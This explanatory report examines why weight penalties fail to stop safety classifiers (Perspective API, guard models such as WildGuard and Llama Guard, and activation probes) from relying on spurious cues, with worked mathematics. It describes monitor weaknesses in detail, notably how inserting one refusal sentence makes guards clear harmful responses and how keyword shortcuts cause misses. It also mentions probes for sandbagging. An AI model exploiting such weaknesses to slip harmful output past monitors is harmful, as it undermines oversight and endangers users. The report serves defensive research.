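# Regularisation and spurious cues in safety classifiers

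## What is a safety classifier, and when does it rely on a spurious cue?

A safety classifier is a trained model that labels text, or the internal activity of an AI system, as harmful or harmless, honest or dishonest. Companies use these classifiers to block dangerous requests, withhold harmful answers and hide abusive comments. Researchers use them to measure how often a language model produces harmful text. A safety classifier learns from labelled examples, and many rules can reproduce the same labels. If the harmful examples in a dataset share some incidental feature, such as a particular word, a classifier can score well by detecting that feature.

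Regularisation is any change to training that limits how closely a model can fit its training data. It is the standard remedy for classifiers that do well on their training examples and badly on new ones. It may not stop a classifier from relying on incidental features, because that problem has a different cause and shows up in different tests.

### Toxicity filters, guard models and probes

A toxicity filter scores short texts for abuse. The best known is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, has offered for free since 2017. It takes a sentence or short text without the surrounding conversation and returns a number between 0 and 1 (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*). Jigsaw defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. The labels come from human raters. In an example from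 *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), a comment that six out of ten raters call toxic has a label of 0.6. Hartmann and colleagues warn that the API's scores correspond neither to agreement among raters nor to severity, and that each user has to choose the score above which a text counts as toxic. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the last day of service is 31 December 2026.

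A guard model is a language model that developers have trained further (fine-tuned) to classify prompts or responses as harmful or not. Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta built one in *Llama Guard* (2023). Its input contains a list of forbidden categories with plain descriptions, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's. The model generates "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories that the text violates. The probability of that first word serves as the score. To build the dataset, the team took opening prompts from an existing collection of harmlessness data, generated a mixture of cooperative and refusing answers with another model, and had in-house experts label the 13,997 pairs. They randomly assigned three quarters of the pairs to training and the rest to evaluation.

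Later datasets can be much larger and depend more on machine-made labels. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a dataset of over 1.19 million examples, some from human annotators and some synthetic. Several language models voted on labels for the examples that had none.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that developers train on a language model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes at each layer while it processes a text. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information about building biological weapons and half harmless. The simplest version averages the activations over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a prompt to get a single vector h. The probe multiplies each entry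 of h by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Since the language model computes the activations anyway, a probe adds almost no computation.

In each case, training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the model's score is far from the correct label. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss over all training examples.

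### Measuring errors

A safety classifier gives each text a score and flags the text if the score is above a chosen threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful examples that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless examples that it flags. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also causes more false alarms. Because nearly all real traffic is harmless, even a small false-positive rate can produce many false alarms. At a rate of 1%, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would flag 10,000 of them.

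AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a classifier's performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example (here, a harmful one) above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A classifier with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the low false-positive rates that matter in use, so Cunningham and colleagues use a variant that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

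### Spurious cues and core features

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine the correct label. A core feature is directly relevant to the label and keeps predicting it when the data come from a different source. In the causal account given in *DDB* (2025), core features determine the correct label, whereas spurious features correlate with it mainly through irrelevant peculiarities of the dataset. For a request to a chatbot, the core feature is roughly what the person is asking for and what an answer would enable them to do. A spurious cue could be a keyword, the length of the prompt or, in a classifier of answers, a polite refusal phrase.

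Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, give the idea a simple mathematical form. In their simulated data, the core feature has the same relation to the label in the training data and the new data. The cue agrees with the label with probability 0.9 in the training data and 0.5 in the new data, where it predicts the label no better than chance.

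*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes cues that come from the world from cues that come from the way people collected the data. Words for weapons, for example, are probably more common in harmful requests than in harmless ones, both in life and in datasets. Data collection can create a cue when the harmful examples come from one website and the harmless ones from another with different formatting. The survey also notes that which features are relevant depends on the task. A swear word is a core feature for a filter meant to catch profanity, but at best a cue for one meant to catch threats.

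In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, but machine learning researchers use the word more loosely. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) found that they object to a correlation on any of four grounds: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a human would not use it, or its use does social harm. The definition above uses the first two. The other two can apply to correlations outside that definition, since a rule that no human would use may still work on every source of data.

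### Groups and the overall score

To measure reliance on a cue, researchers divide the test examples into groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, form one group for every combination of label and cue. Suppose that the suspected cue is the word "kill", and that it mostly appears in harmful prompts:

| | Contains "kill" | Does not contain "kill" |
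|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Asks for help with a murder: cue and label agree | Asks how to break into a neighbour's email: conflict |
| Harmless | Asks how to kill a frozen program: conflict | Asks for a soup recipe: cue and label agree |

A conflict group contains examples in which the cue points to the wrong label. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) uses "bias-aligning" for the opposite case, in which the label and cue tend to occur together. Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. This is usually the group with the fewest training examples, but *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) notes that it can be a different one, because the smallest group depends only on the data while the worst group can vary between classifiers. The same paper treats a large drop from average to worst-group accuracy as a strong sign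 that a model relies on a spurious correlation.

An invented example shows why the overall score is such a poor guide. A test set has 10,000 prompts. Half are harmful, and all of those contain "kill". Of the 5,000 harmless prompts, 100 contain the word too, and these make up the conflict group. The classifier is right on 99% of the other 9,900 prompts and on 20% of the 100:

(9,900 × 0.99 + 100 × 0.20) / 10,000 = (9,801 + 20) / 10,000 = 98.2%

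The conflict group makes up 1% of the test, so the overall score is 98.2% even though worst-group accuracy is 20%. A classifier that ignored the word and was right 99% of the time in every group would score 99.0% overall. If it instead got every conflict example wrong, its score would fall by only one percentage point, to 98.0%.

Errors on the 100 conflict prompts barely affect AUROC. These prompts are 2% of the harmless examples, so they appear in 2% of the pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. Even if the classifier ranked all of those pairs wrongly, AUROC would fall by at most 0.02.

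Overall accuracy falls when conflict examples become more common. If they made up 30% of the traffic on a programmers' help site, and accuracy within each group stayed the same, overall accuracy would drop to 75.3%. Worst-group accuracy would have shown this weakness in advance, but the estimate of 20% has a standard error of 4 percentage points because it is based on only 100 examples. Computing worst-group accuracy also requires someone to mark which examples contain the cue, which is impossible for a cue nobody has thought of.

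### Overfitting and cues that run through a whole source

A model overfits when it learns coincidences in a small training sample. If five of 200 training prompts mention gardens and all five happen to be harmful, a flexible classifier may learn to flag any prompt that mentions gardens. The coincidence is unlikely to recur in other prompts from the same source, so the mistake shows up when the developers test the classifier on examples they held back from training.

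Developers usually test a classifier with a random split, which means they shuffle the dataset, train on one part and test on the rest. Both parts then come from the same distribution, with the same raters, websites and habits of wording. If a cue agrees with the label in 99% of the dataset's examples, it also agrees in about 99% of the examples in each part. A classifier that relies on the cue therefore labels nearly all the test examples correctly and appears to work well.

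In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use this difference to classify decision rules. Rules that use overfitting features work on the training data but fail on a random test split. Rules that use shortcut features, which this report calls spurious cues, pass the random split but fail on data that differ systematically from the training data. In their toy example, a network sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learns these positions, so it easily sorts new pictures with the same layout but guesses at random when the positions no longer match the training pattern.

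More data from the same source weakens the coincidental link between gardening and harm, because a larger sample includes harmless gardening questions. It doesn't remove a cue that comes from the source itself, which is as common in a million examples as in a thousand. Geirhos and colleagues therefore see no prospect that larger datasets alone will eliminate shortcut opportunities.

One recent training set shows how easily such a cue can arise. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a prompt classifier trained on 13,000 harmful prompts from Anthropic's red-team data, a collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers, and 13,000 harmless prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions. Any difference in style between the two collections therefore predicts the label. The test uses harmful prompts from other datasets, which makes it more demanding than a random split, but its 2,000 harmless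 prompts also come from AlpacaEval. A classifier that had only learned to recognise AlpacaEval's style could pass, though the composition of the data cannot show whether this one did.

Some developers design their data to reduce this risk. The Qwen Team pairs unsafe prompts with safe ones of similar form, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake, so that the verb "make" does not predict the label. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) includes harmless prompts that resemble a harmful one in topic, vocabulary or form and differ only in intent.

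A classifier can also overfit and rely on a cue at the same time. A large network may use the cue for most of its training data and memorise the few conflict examples. Its training accuracy is then perfect in every group, but it misclassifies new conflict examples. Sagawa and colleagues study this case and group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), an alternative to ordinary training that minimises the worst group's loss instead of the average loss.

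### Regularisation and the weight penalty

The most common form of regularisation is a weight penalty, a term added to the training loss that grows with the size of the model's weights. For a linear probe, Holstege and colleagues write the penalised loss as

L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)) + τ‖w‖²

Here n is the number of training examples, xᵢ is the vector of features of example i, and yᵢ is its label, +1 or −1. The vector w holds the weights, and w·xᵢ is the probe's raw score before conversion to a probability. The first term is the average loss, which is small when the raw scores have the same sign as the labels and are far from zero. The second is the L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights times a constant τ that sets its strength. Setting τ = 0 gives ordinary training. As τ grows, a large weight must reduce the average loss by more to offset its penalty. For a neural network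 the penalty has the same form and can cover all the weights.

Other forms of regularisation work differently:

- The L1 penalty uses the sum of the weights' absolute values, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero.
- Early stopping ends training before the model has fitted its training data completely.
- Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of a network at each training step.

The first term in the penalised loss depends on the labels and the second on the size of the weights, so neither distinguishes core features from spurious ones. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out that the objective in ordinary training also does not account for the spurious attribute, so a model will favour a strongly correlated cue that is relatively easy to learn.

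The usual method of choosing τ can also miss the cue. McGill University's course notes, *Regularization*, explain that no rule gives the right strength in advance. Developers try several values and keep the one that does best on a validation set, a batch of examples they keep out of training. If that batch is a random sample from the same source as the training data, it shares the cue, and the value of τ that does best may be one that makes the classifier depend more heavily on the cue.

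## Which spurious cues have been found in safety classifiers?

Researchers first documented spurious cues in toxicity filters. In 2017 a team at Jigsaw showed that one of its classifiers gave high toxicity scores to harmless comments that mentioned certain groups, such as gay people. In 2019 two other teams found that classifiers trained on labelled tweets flagged African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, far more often than other English. More recent studies have found that some guard models and probes rely on question words, alarming vocabulary or polite refusals. Others rely on the formatting of a whole dataset, and some lie detectors rely on whether the model was following its instructions.

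### Identity terms and dialect

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a neural network trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which human raters had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In the test set, which came from the same collection, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If that share also holds for the training data, Bayes' rule gives the proportion of comments containing "gay" that were toxic:

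0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 58%

The same calculation for "white", which appeared in 0.9% of toxic comments and 0.7% of all comments, gives about 12%, close to the average. The raters may have labelled every comment correctly, but the collection contained few neutral comments about gay people, so the network had few examples from which to learn the difference between the word "gay" itself and its use in abuse. This led to false alarms, such as an unreasonably high toxicity score for "I am a gay man".

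To correct this, the team added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms. It assumed they were non-toxic, and a check of 1,000 confirmed this for 99.5% of them. Comment length was also a cue, since toxic comments tend to be short, so the team balanced the data separately for each range of lengths. It then tested the network on 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, made by filling templates with different identity terms. The variation in false-positive rates between terms fell by 29%, while adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages didn't reduce it. On ordinary test comments, AUROC was 0.960 before the repair and 0.959 after it, so neither the problem nor the improvement could be detected from the usual test.

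In the case of dialect, some of the labels were themselves doubtful. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two widely used collections of tweets. The first contains 24,783 tweets found by searching for terms from a hate-speech database. Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary and found a correlation of 0.42 between African American English and the label "offensive". A classifier trained on these tweets wrongly labelled as offensive 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English and 9.0% of those in English typical of white users.

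In the second collection, of about 100,000 tweets, the dialect cue caused both false alarms and missed harm. The classifier wrongly called 26.0% of African American English tweets abusive, against 4.5% of white-aligned English tweets. It also labelled as clean 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that raters had marked as hateful, abusive or spam, against 4.2% of those in African American English.

Sap and colleagues tested how much the raters contributed. They asked paid workers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone, and scored the answers 0 for no, 0.5 for maybe and 1 for yes. The average for African American English tweets was 0.55. It fell to 0.44 among workers who saw a note about the dialect, and to the same level among those asked to consider the author's likely race. About three quarters of the workers were white. The false-alarm rates above are based on the original raters'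 labels, so if those raters also misread the dialect, the true rates are probably higher.

The problem extended beyond these two collections. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. Sap and colleagues also tried two harmless phrases in African American English on Perspective API, which gave them toxicity scores of at least 90% and gave their equivalents in general American English 7% or less.

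### Question words and commands in guard models

Developers of guard models often use language models to write training prompts, and these prompts tend to follow patterns. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for such patterns in WildGuardMix, the public training set of the guard model WildGuard. Its harmless prompts are typically questions and its harmful prompts are typically commands to write or create something, although a request's form doesn't determine whether it is harmful.

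The team ranked words by a measure called local mutual information:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

Here p(w, y) is how often word w occurs with label y, p(y | w) is the probability of the label given the word, and p(y) is the label's overall probability. A word gets a high value if it is common and occurs mostly with one label. The five tokens most strongly associated with the harmless label were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can".

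To test for false alarms, the team made strings of up to 100 words drawn at random from the 100 words most associated with harm. The strings contained no coherent request, yet WildGuard and another guard, NemoGuard, generally flagged more of them as the number of words grew. This effect was weaker for strings of random vocabulary. To test for missed harm, the team added words from the harmless list to 683 harmful prompts. Wrongly accepted prompts rose to 20 for WildGuard and 135 for NemoGuard. Their ordinary detection rates on that benchmark, 99.2% for WildGuard and 94.2% for NemoGuard, imply about five and 40 misses without any added words.

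These inputs don't resemble what people type into a chatbot, and it is debatable whether a string of alarming words has a correct label. Tasawong and colleagues also compared the vocabulary of six benchmarks with WildGuard's accuracy on them. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, so low precision means that a large share of the flagged prompts are harmless.

| Prompts | Words from the harmless list, in harmless prompts | Words from the harmful list, in harmless prompts | WildGuard's precision |
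|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's training set | 33.0% | 16.5% | – |
| XSTest | 29.4% | 13.2% | 98.4% |
| WildGuardTest | 17.5% | 27.6% | 92.6% |
| OR-Bench | 14.6% | 29.8% | 39.9% |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% | 23.8% | 57.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7.3% | 26.3% | 58.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7% | 31.2% | 68.8% |

WildGuard is most precise on XSTest, whose harmless prompts have nearly the same mix of words as the training set. On other benchmarks, precision is only loosely related to this similarity. It is higher on JailbreakBench than on OR-Bench, although JailbreakBench's harmless prompts are less like the training data. Precision also depends on what share of a benchmark is harmful, which makes comparisons between benchmarks hard to interpret. There is also some evidence that WildGuard does not rely strongly on keywords. The harmful prompts in XSTest contain far more words from the harmless list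 (36.2%) than from the harmful list (13.5%), yet WildGuard catches 91.5% of them.

The team then tried to subtract the effect of keywords without retraining the guard. For each prompt X it shuffled the words, which destroys the grammar and keeps the vocabulary, and ran the guard on the result. The corrected output was

f(X) − α · λ · f(shuffled X)

where f is the guard's raw output, α sets the strength of the correction and λ depends on the proportion of listed words in the prompt. At full strength, correcting for harm-associated words raised average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered the share of harmful prompts caught (the recall) from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for the harmless list had the opposite effect: recall rose to 95.0% and precision fell to 65.1%. Some loss is unsurprising, because a shuffled request for a bomb still contains the word "bomb", which is evidence about what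 the person wants. Moving the decision threshold also trades precision against recall, so these averages are weak evidence that the correction removed the spurious part of the signal in particular.

### Phrasing and alarming words in probes

A probe works on a language model's activations, which might represent the meaning of a prompt as well as its wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes for malicious prompts use that meaning. They took harmless prompts from general instruction collections, such as Alpaca and Dolly, and harmful ones from safety benchmarks, such as AdvBench and HarmBench. The probes used the model's last-layer activations at the last token of each prompt. Their accuracy was above 98% on random test splits, but they missed most harmful prompts from collections that weren't in their training data.

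The first of three studies compared the probes with naive Bayes, a simple statistical method that here only counted single words and short word sequences. Naive Bayes was 84% to 100% accurate on the same kind of data, and mostly above 95%, so vocabulary alone was enough to separate the two collections. The probes may not have used vocabulary, though, since a classifier that understood every prompt would score just as well.

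The second study is better evidence. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent and keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. They then ran probes for three models on these harmless prompts, and the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of them as harmful.

In the third study, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the cleaned prompts without changing their harmless meaning. The Llama-3.1-8B probe's accuracy on the cleaned AdvBench prompts rose from 20.6% to 96.0% after the rewording. Across the three models and two benchmarks, accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned the typical phrasing of the harmful benchmarks. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts that contained alarming vocabulary, such as a question about killing a Python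 process.

This result arose because Wang and colleagues took the harmful and harmless prompts from different collections, as in the training set for *Reflex-Guard*, so style predicted the label. In these tests both cues caused false alarms. Reliance on phrasing could also explain why the probes missed harmful prompts from other benchmarks, but the rewording experiment used only harmless prompts, so it doesn't test this directly. One weakness of the cleaning procedure is that GPT-4o was told to choose replacement words that look or sound like the originals, which may have left some prompts odd or still faintly suspicious.

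Changing the layer or the type of classifier made little difference. A small neural network did no better on cleaned prompts than a support vector machine (the classifier used in the main experiments), with accuracies between about 23% and 30%. However, when Wang and colleagues asked the language models whether a prompt was harmful, the models were right on at least 96.5% of the prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench and at least 99.8% of the harmless ones. The models could distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the probes could fit their training data without using that ability.

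*The Illusion of Intent*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes probes as sophisticated keyword counters. According to its abstract, AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 in several language models after highly predictive words were removed. A score that far below chance means that the probe still separated the two classes, but in the wrong order. It ranked the harmless prompt above the harmful one in more than 90% of pairs, so reversing its verdicts would produce an AUROC above 0.90.

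One possible cause is an uneven edit. If it removed the alarming words from harmful prompts but left a few in harmless ones, a classifier that counts keywords would rank the harmless prompts as more harmful. That would support the paper's main claim, but the size of the fall would then reflect the edit more than how much the probe relies on words in normal use. Deleting words can also delete the harmful meaning. A request to build a bomb is no longer clearly dangerous without "bomb", and even a perfect classifier would do worse on it. The paper's other test avoids this problem by using pairs of prompts that share their vocabulary but differ in intent, and standard probes showed weaknesses there too.

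*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a second ICML paper of the same year, found a smaller effect in probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out text that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points. The behaviours and the filtering differ from those in *The Illusion of Intent*, so the two sets of figures don't contradict each other.

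Specialist vocabulary also causes false alarms. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) examines streaming probes, which monitor a model's activations in real time. Ordinary streaming probes often flag harmless prompts that contain sensitive biological terms. The paper proposes training probes to combine evidence from several parts of a text before flagging it.

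Other results suggest that probes can detect more than words. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that a single linear direction in the activations separated harmful from harmless prompts in 12 models, and that it also worked on three benchmarks held out from training. One hundred examples of each class were enough to find the direction. XSTest contains harmless prompts that sound aggressive, which a classifier that only counts keywords should have difficulty telling apart from harmful ones. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.000 on this comparison in six model variants.

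The most recent evidence comes from *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which tests whether probes detect anything beyond the words of a prompt and concludes that they do, but only partly. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, probes clearly outperformed a classifier that used only words. Much of this advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

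A classifier can have a perfect AUROC and a false-alarm rate of 42%, because AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. If every harmless but aggressive prompt scores 0.6 and every harmful one 0.9, AUROC is 1, but a threshold of 0.5 flags them all. The same paper found that a threshold chosen on one dataset didn't transfer to another. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports that a deployed guard with an AUROC of 0.94 caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

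### Refusal phrases in guard models

Guards that judge a chatbot's answers can pick up a cue from the chatbot's manners. An answer may contain a polite refusal and still supply the dangerous information. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that such answers are almost absent from two widely used training sets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train, the second of which belongs to a family of guards called GuardReasoner. They counted the labels on all responses to harmful prompts:

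| Response | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, labelled harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| No refusal, labelled harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| No refusal, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Refusal, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Total | 21,286 | 43,074 |

The imbalance fits how developers often produce such data. They get harmless responses from models with safety training, which tend to refuse harmful requests, and harmful responses from models without it. A rule that labels every refusal harmless and every other response harmful would be right for 89% of the responses in WildGuardMix ((10,651 + 8,341) / 21,286) and 93% of those in GR-Train. WildGuardMix contains no harmful responses that include a refusal, so a guard trained on it is never penalised for treating a refusal as proof that a response is harmless.

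To find out whether guards had learned this, Feng and colleagues inserted one refusing sentence into responses known to be harmful and changed nothing else. They consider this a cleaner test than adding lists of keywords, which can alter the meaning of a prompt. They used three refusing sentences and, as controls, three sentences that didn't refuse. A guard fails on a harmful response if at least one of the three sentences, placed at the start, changes its verdict from harmful to harmless. The next table gives each guard's failure rate across all 282 harmful responses in WildGuardTest. The last column gives the rate after a repair that the team applied to seven of the guards.

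| Guard | Harmful responses caught before insertion | Failure rate, refusing sentences | Failure rate, control sentences | Failure rate, refusing sentences, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% | 8.5% |
| LlamaGuard3-1B | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
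| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 76.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% | – |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% | – |

WildGuard-7B initially caught 67.4% of the harmful responses, so a failure rate of 37.7% means that it later wrongly cleared 56% of those. The control sentences had almost no effect, so the failures weren't caused merely by inserting a sentence. The failure rate reached 59.4% in one of the other combinations of test set and position. The same correlation in the data might also cause false alarms on harmless answers that don't refuse, but the experiment measured only changes from harmful to harmless.

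The guard seems to respond to the idea of refusal rather than to one particular word. With WildGuard-7B, the effect was larger when the inserted text expressed a refusal more completely, and a fragment that expressed no refusal had no effect. Five of the guards also report whether a response refuses the request, but this judgement explains only part of the problem. When an inserted sentence led WildGuard-7B to judge a harmful response safe, the guard also changed its refusal label in 62% of cases. For Qwen3Guard-8B the figure was 19%.

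The two Nemotron guards at the bottom of the table were trained on Aegis2 data, and refusing sentences affected them little more than the controls did. Aegis2 includes 5,200 added synthetic safe responses, many of which explain the harm, offer other help or change the subject, so harmless answers in the data take many forms besides a plain refusal. This variety probably helped, but the guards also differ in their underlying models and training methods. A firmer test would train the same model with and without the extra responses.

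Smaller guards were generally more vulnerable. Feng and colleagues compared a small and a large version from each of three families, on two test sets and with the sentence in three positions. On average, the small version's failure rate was higher by 6.3 percentage points for GuardReasoner, 7.5 for LlamaGuard3 and 7.0 for Qwen3Guard. The large version failed more often in two of the 18 comparisons. Large guards can still be vulnerable, as GuardReasoner-8B failed on 16.0% of the responses.

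The repair leaves the guard's weights as they are and switches off some of its components. These are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and neurons, which process the information at each token. The procedure learns a mask M that sorts the components into a part to keep and a part to remove, by minimising

L = λ₁ · L_correct(M) + λ₂ · L_shortcut(1 − M) + γ · L_sparse

The first term is small when the kept components reproduce the guard's normal verdicts. The second is small when the other components reproduce the mistaken verdicts that follow a refusing sentence. The third is a form of regularisation that penalises the procedure for removing many components, but it only limits how much is removed. The procedure uses up to 300 cases in which a refusing sentence had changed the guard's verdict to choose which components to remove, so someone must already have identified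 the cue.

The procedure switched off between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components, depending on the guard. The average failure rate across the seven guards fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. It fell by a similar proportion on the Aegis2 test set and on BeaverTails, which was not used in the repair. The two GuardReasoner models improved least. The choice of components also matters a great deal. When the team let the procedure switch off only neurons in WildGuard-7B, the failure rate dropped to zero, but the guard then caught just 30% of harmful responses even without an inserted sentence.

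Feng and colleagues report that the repair broadly preserved ordinary performance, as measured by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The average F1 on WildGuardTest barely changed after the repair, from 75.3% to 75.0%, but the mix of errors shifted for at least one guard. LlamaGuard3-1B caught 77.3% of the unmodified harmful responses, up from 64.2%, while its F1 fell from 66.8% to 65.3%. These figures imply that its precision fell from about 70% to 56%, so some of its improvement came from flagging more responses of every kind, including harmless ones. By the same calculation, WildGuard-7B's precision fell less, from about 87% to 81%, while its failure rate fell from 37.7% to 2.9%.

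## Why does a weight penalty not tell a spurious cue from a real one?

An L2 penalty discourages the use of features with small values more than features with large ones. Suppose one feature takes the values +5 and −5 and another takes +1 and −1. The larger feature can move the classifier's score by 1 with a weight of 0.2, which adds 0.2² × τ = 0.04τ to the loss. The smaller feature needs a weight of 1 and adds τ, 25 times as much. These amounts are the same whether or not either feature is relevant to the correct label.

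A weight penalty shifts a classifier towards features that vary widely and also predict the training labels. A refusal phrase or a dataset's formatting can meet both conditions.

### The penalty along the principal directions

A probe's features are activations, and a cue such as formatting usually affects many of them at once. The relevant scale is therefore the variance of the data along a direction, meaning a weighted combination of activations. The principal directions u₁, u₂ and so on are the perpendicular eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, and the eigenvalue λⱼ is the variance along uⱼ.

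Holstege and colleagues rewrite the penalty in terms of these directions. Assume that every feature has mean zero, and define

zⱼ = (uⱼ·x) / √λⱼ  and  vⱼ = √λⱼ (uⱼ·w)

Here zⱼ is an example's position along direction j, rescaled to have variance 1, and vⱼ is the matching weight. The factors √λⱼ cancel in the score but remain in the penalty:

w·x = Σⱼ vⱼ zⱼ

‖w‖² = Σⱼ (uⱼ·w)² = Σⱼ vⱼ² / λⱼ

The sums omit directions in which the data do not vary, because a weight there would add to the penalty without changing any training score. Since each zⱼ has variance 1, vⱼ² is the variance that direction j contributes to the score. The same contribution adds 100 times less to the penalty along a direction with 100 times the variance. This holds for every τ and for any loss that depends only on the scores.

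The effect also appears in real networks. Holstege and colleagues trained probes on the final-layer activations of networks for two image tasks and one text task. Variance differed greatly between directions, and ordinary probes aligned with the directions of largest variance. Whitening, which gives every direction the same variance before training, removes the difference in penalty. But a high-variance direction need not be spurious, and Holstege and colleagues suggest that the spurious cue in the text task, the presence of negation words, may not lie along one.

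### A worked example with two features

Let the label y be +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless, each in half of the examples. The core feature is x_c = y, so it determines the label perfectly. The cue is x_s = 5a, where a is +1 or −1 and equals y in 90% of examples. Its correlation with the label is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The classifier flags an example if its score, w_c x_c + w_s x_s, is above zero. Squared loss makes it possible to solve for the weights exactly, so training minimises

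average of (y − w_c x_c − w_s x_s)² + τ(w_c² + w_s²)

The average of x_c² is 1, that of x_s² is 25, and that of x_c x_s is 5 × 0.8 = 4. The averages of y x_c and y x_s are 1 and 4. Setting the derivatives with respect to both weights to zero gives

(1 + τ) w_c + 4 w_s = 1

4 w_c + (25 + τ) w_s = 4

and the solution is

w_c = (9 + τ) / (τ² + 26τ + 9)  and  w_s = 4τ / (τ² + 26τ + 9)

The next table lists the results for several values of τ. The score multiplied by y is positive when the verdict is right and negative when it is wrong.

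| τ | Core weight | Cue weight | Score × y where cue and label agree | Score × y in the conflict group | Conflict-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.784 | 0.034 | 0.956 | 0.612 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.278 | 0.111 | 0.833 | −0.278 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.750 | −0.500 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.051 | 0.108 | 0.593 | −0.491 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.009 | 0.032 | 0.167 | −0.150 | 0% |

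Without a penalty, the classifier ignores the cue and gets every example right. At τ = 1, the core feature contributes 0.278 to the score, and the cue contributes 5 × 0.111 = 0.556. In the conflict group these contributions have opposite signs, so the larger contribution from the cue determines the verdict and the classifier gets every example in the group wrong. The score times y in this group is (9 − 19τ) / (τ² + 26τ + 9), which becomes negative when τ exceeds 9/19, or about 0.47.

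At τ = 1, the accurate classifier does not minimise the total because its penalty is 1, even though its loss is zero. The best classifier that uses only the core feature has half the weight and a total of 0.5. The best one that uses only the cue has a total of 0.385, even though it misclassifies a tenth of the examples. The combination in the table has the lowest total, 0.278.

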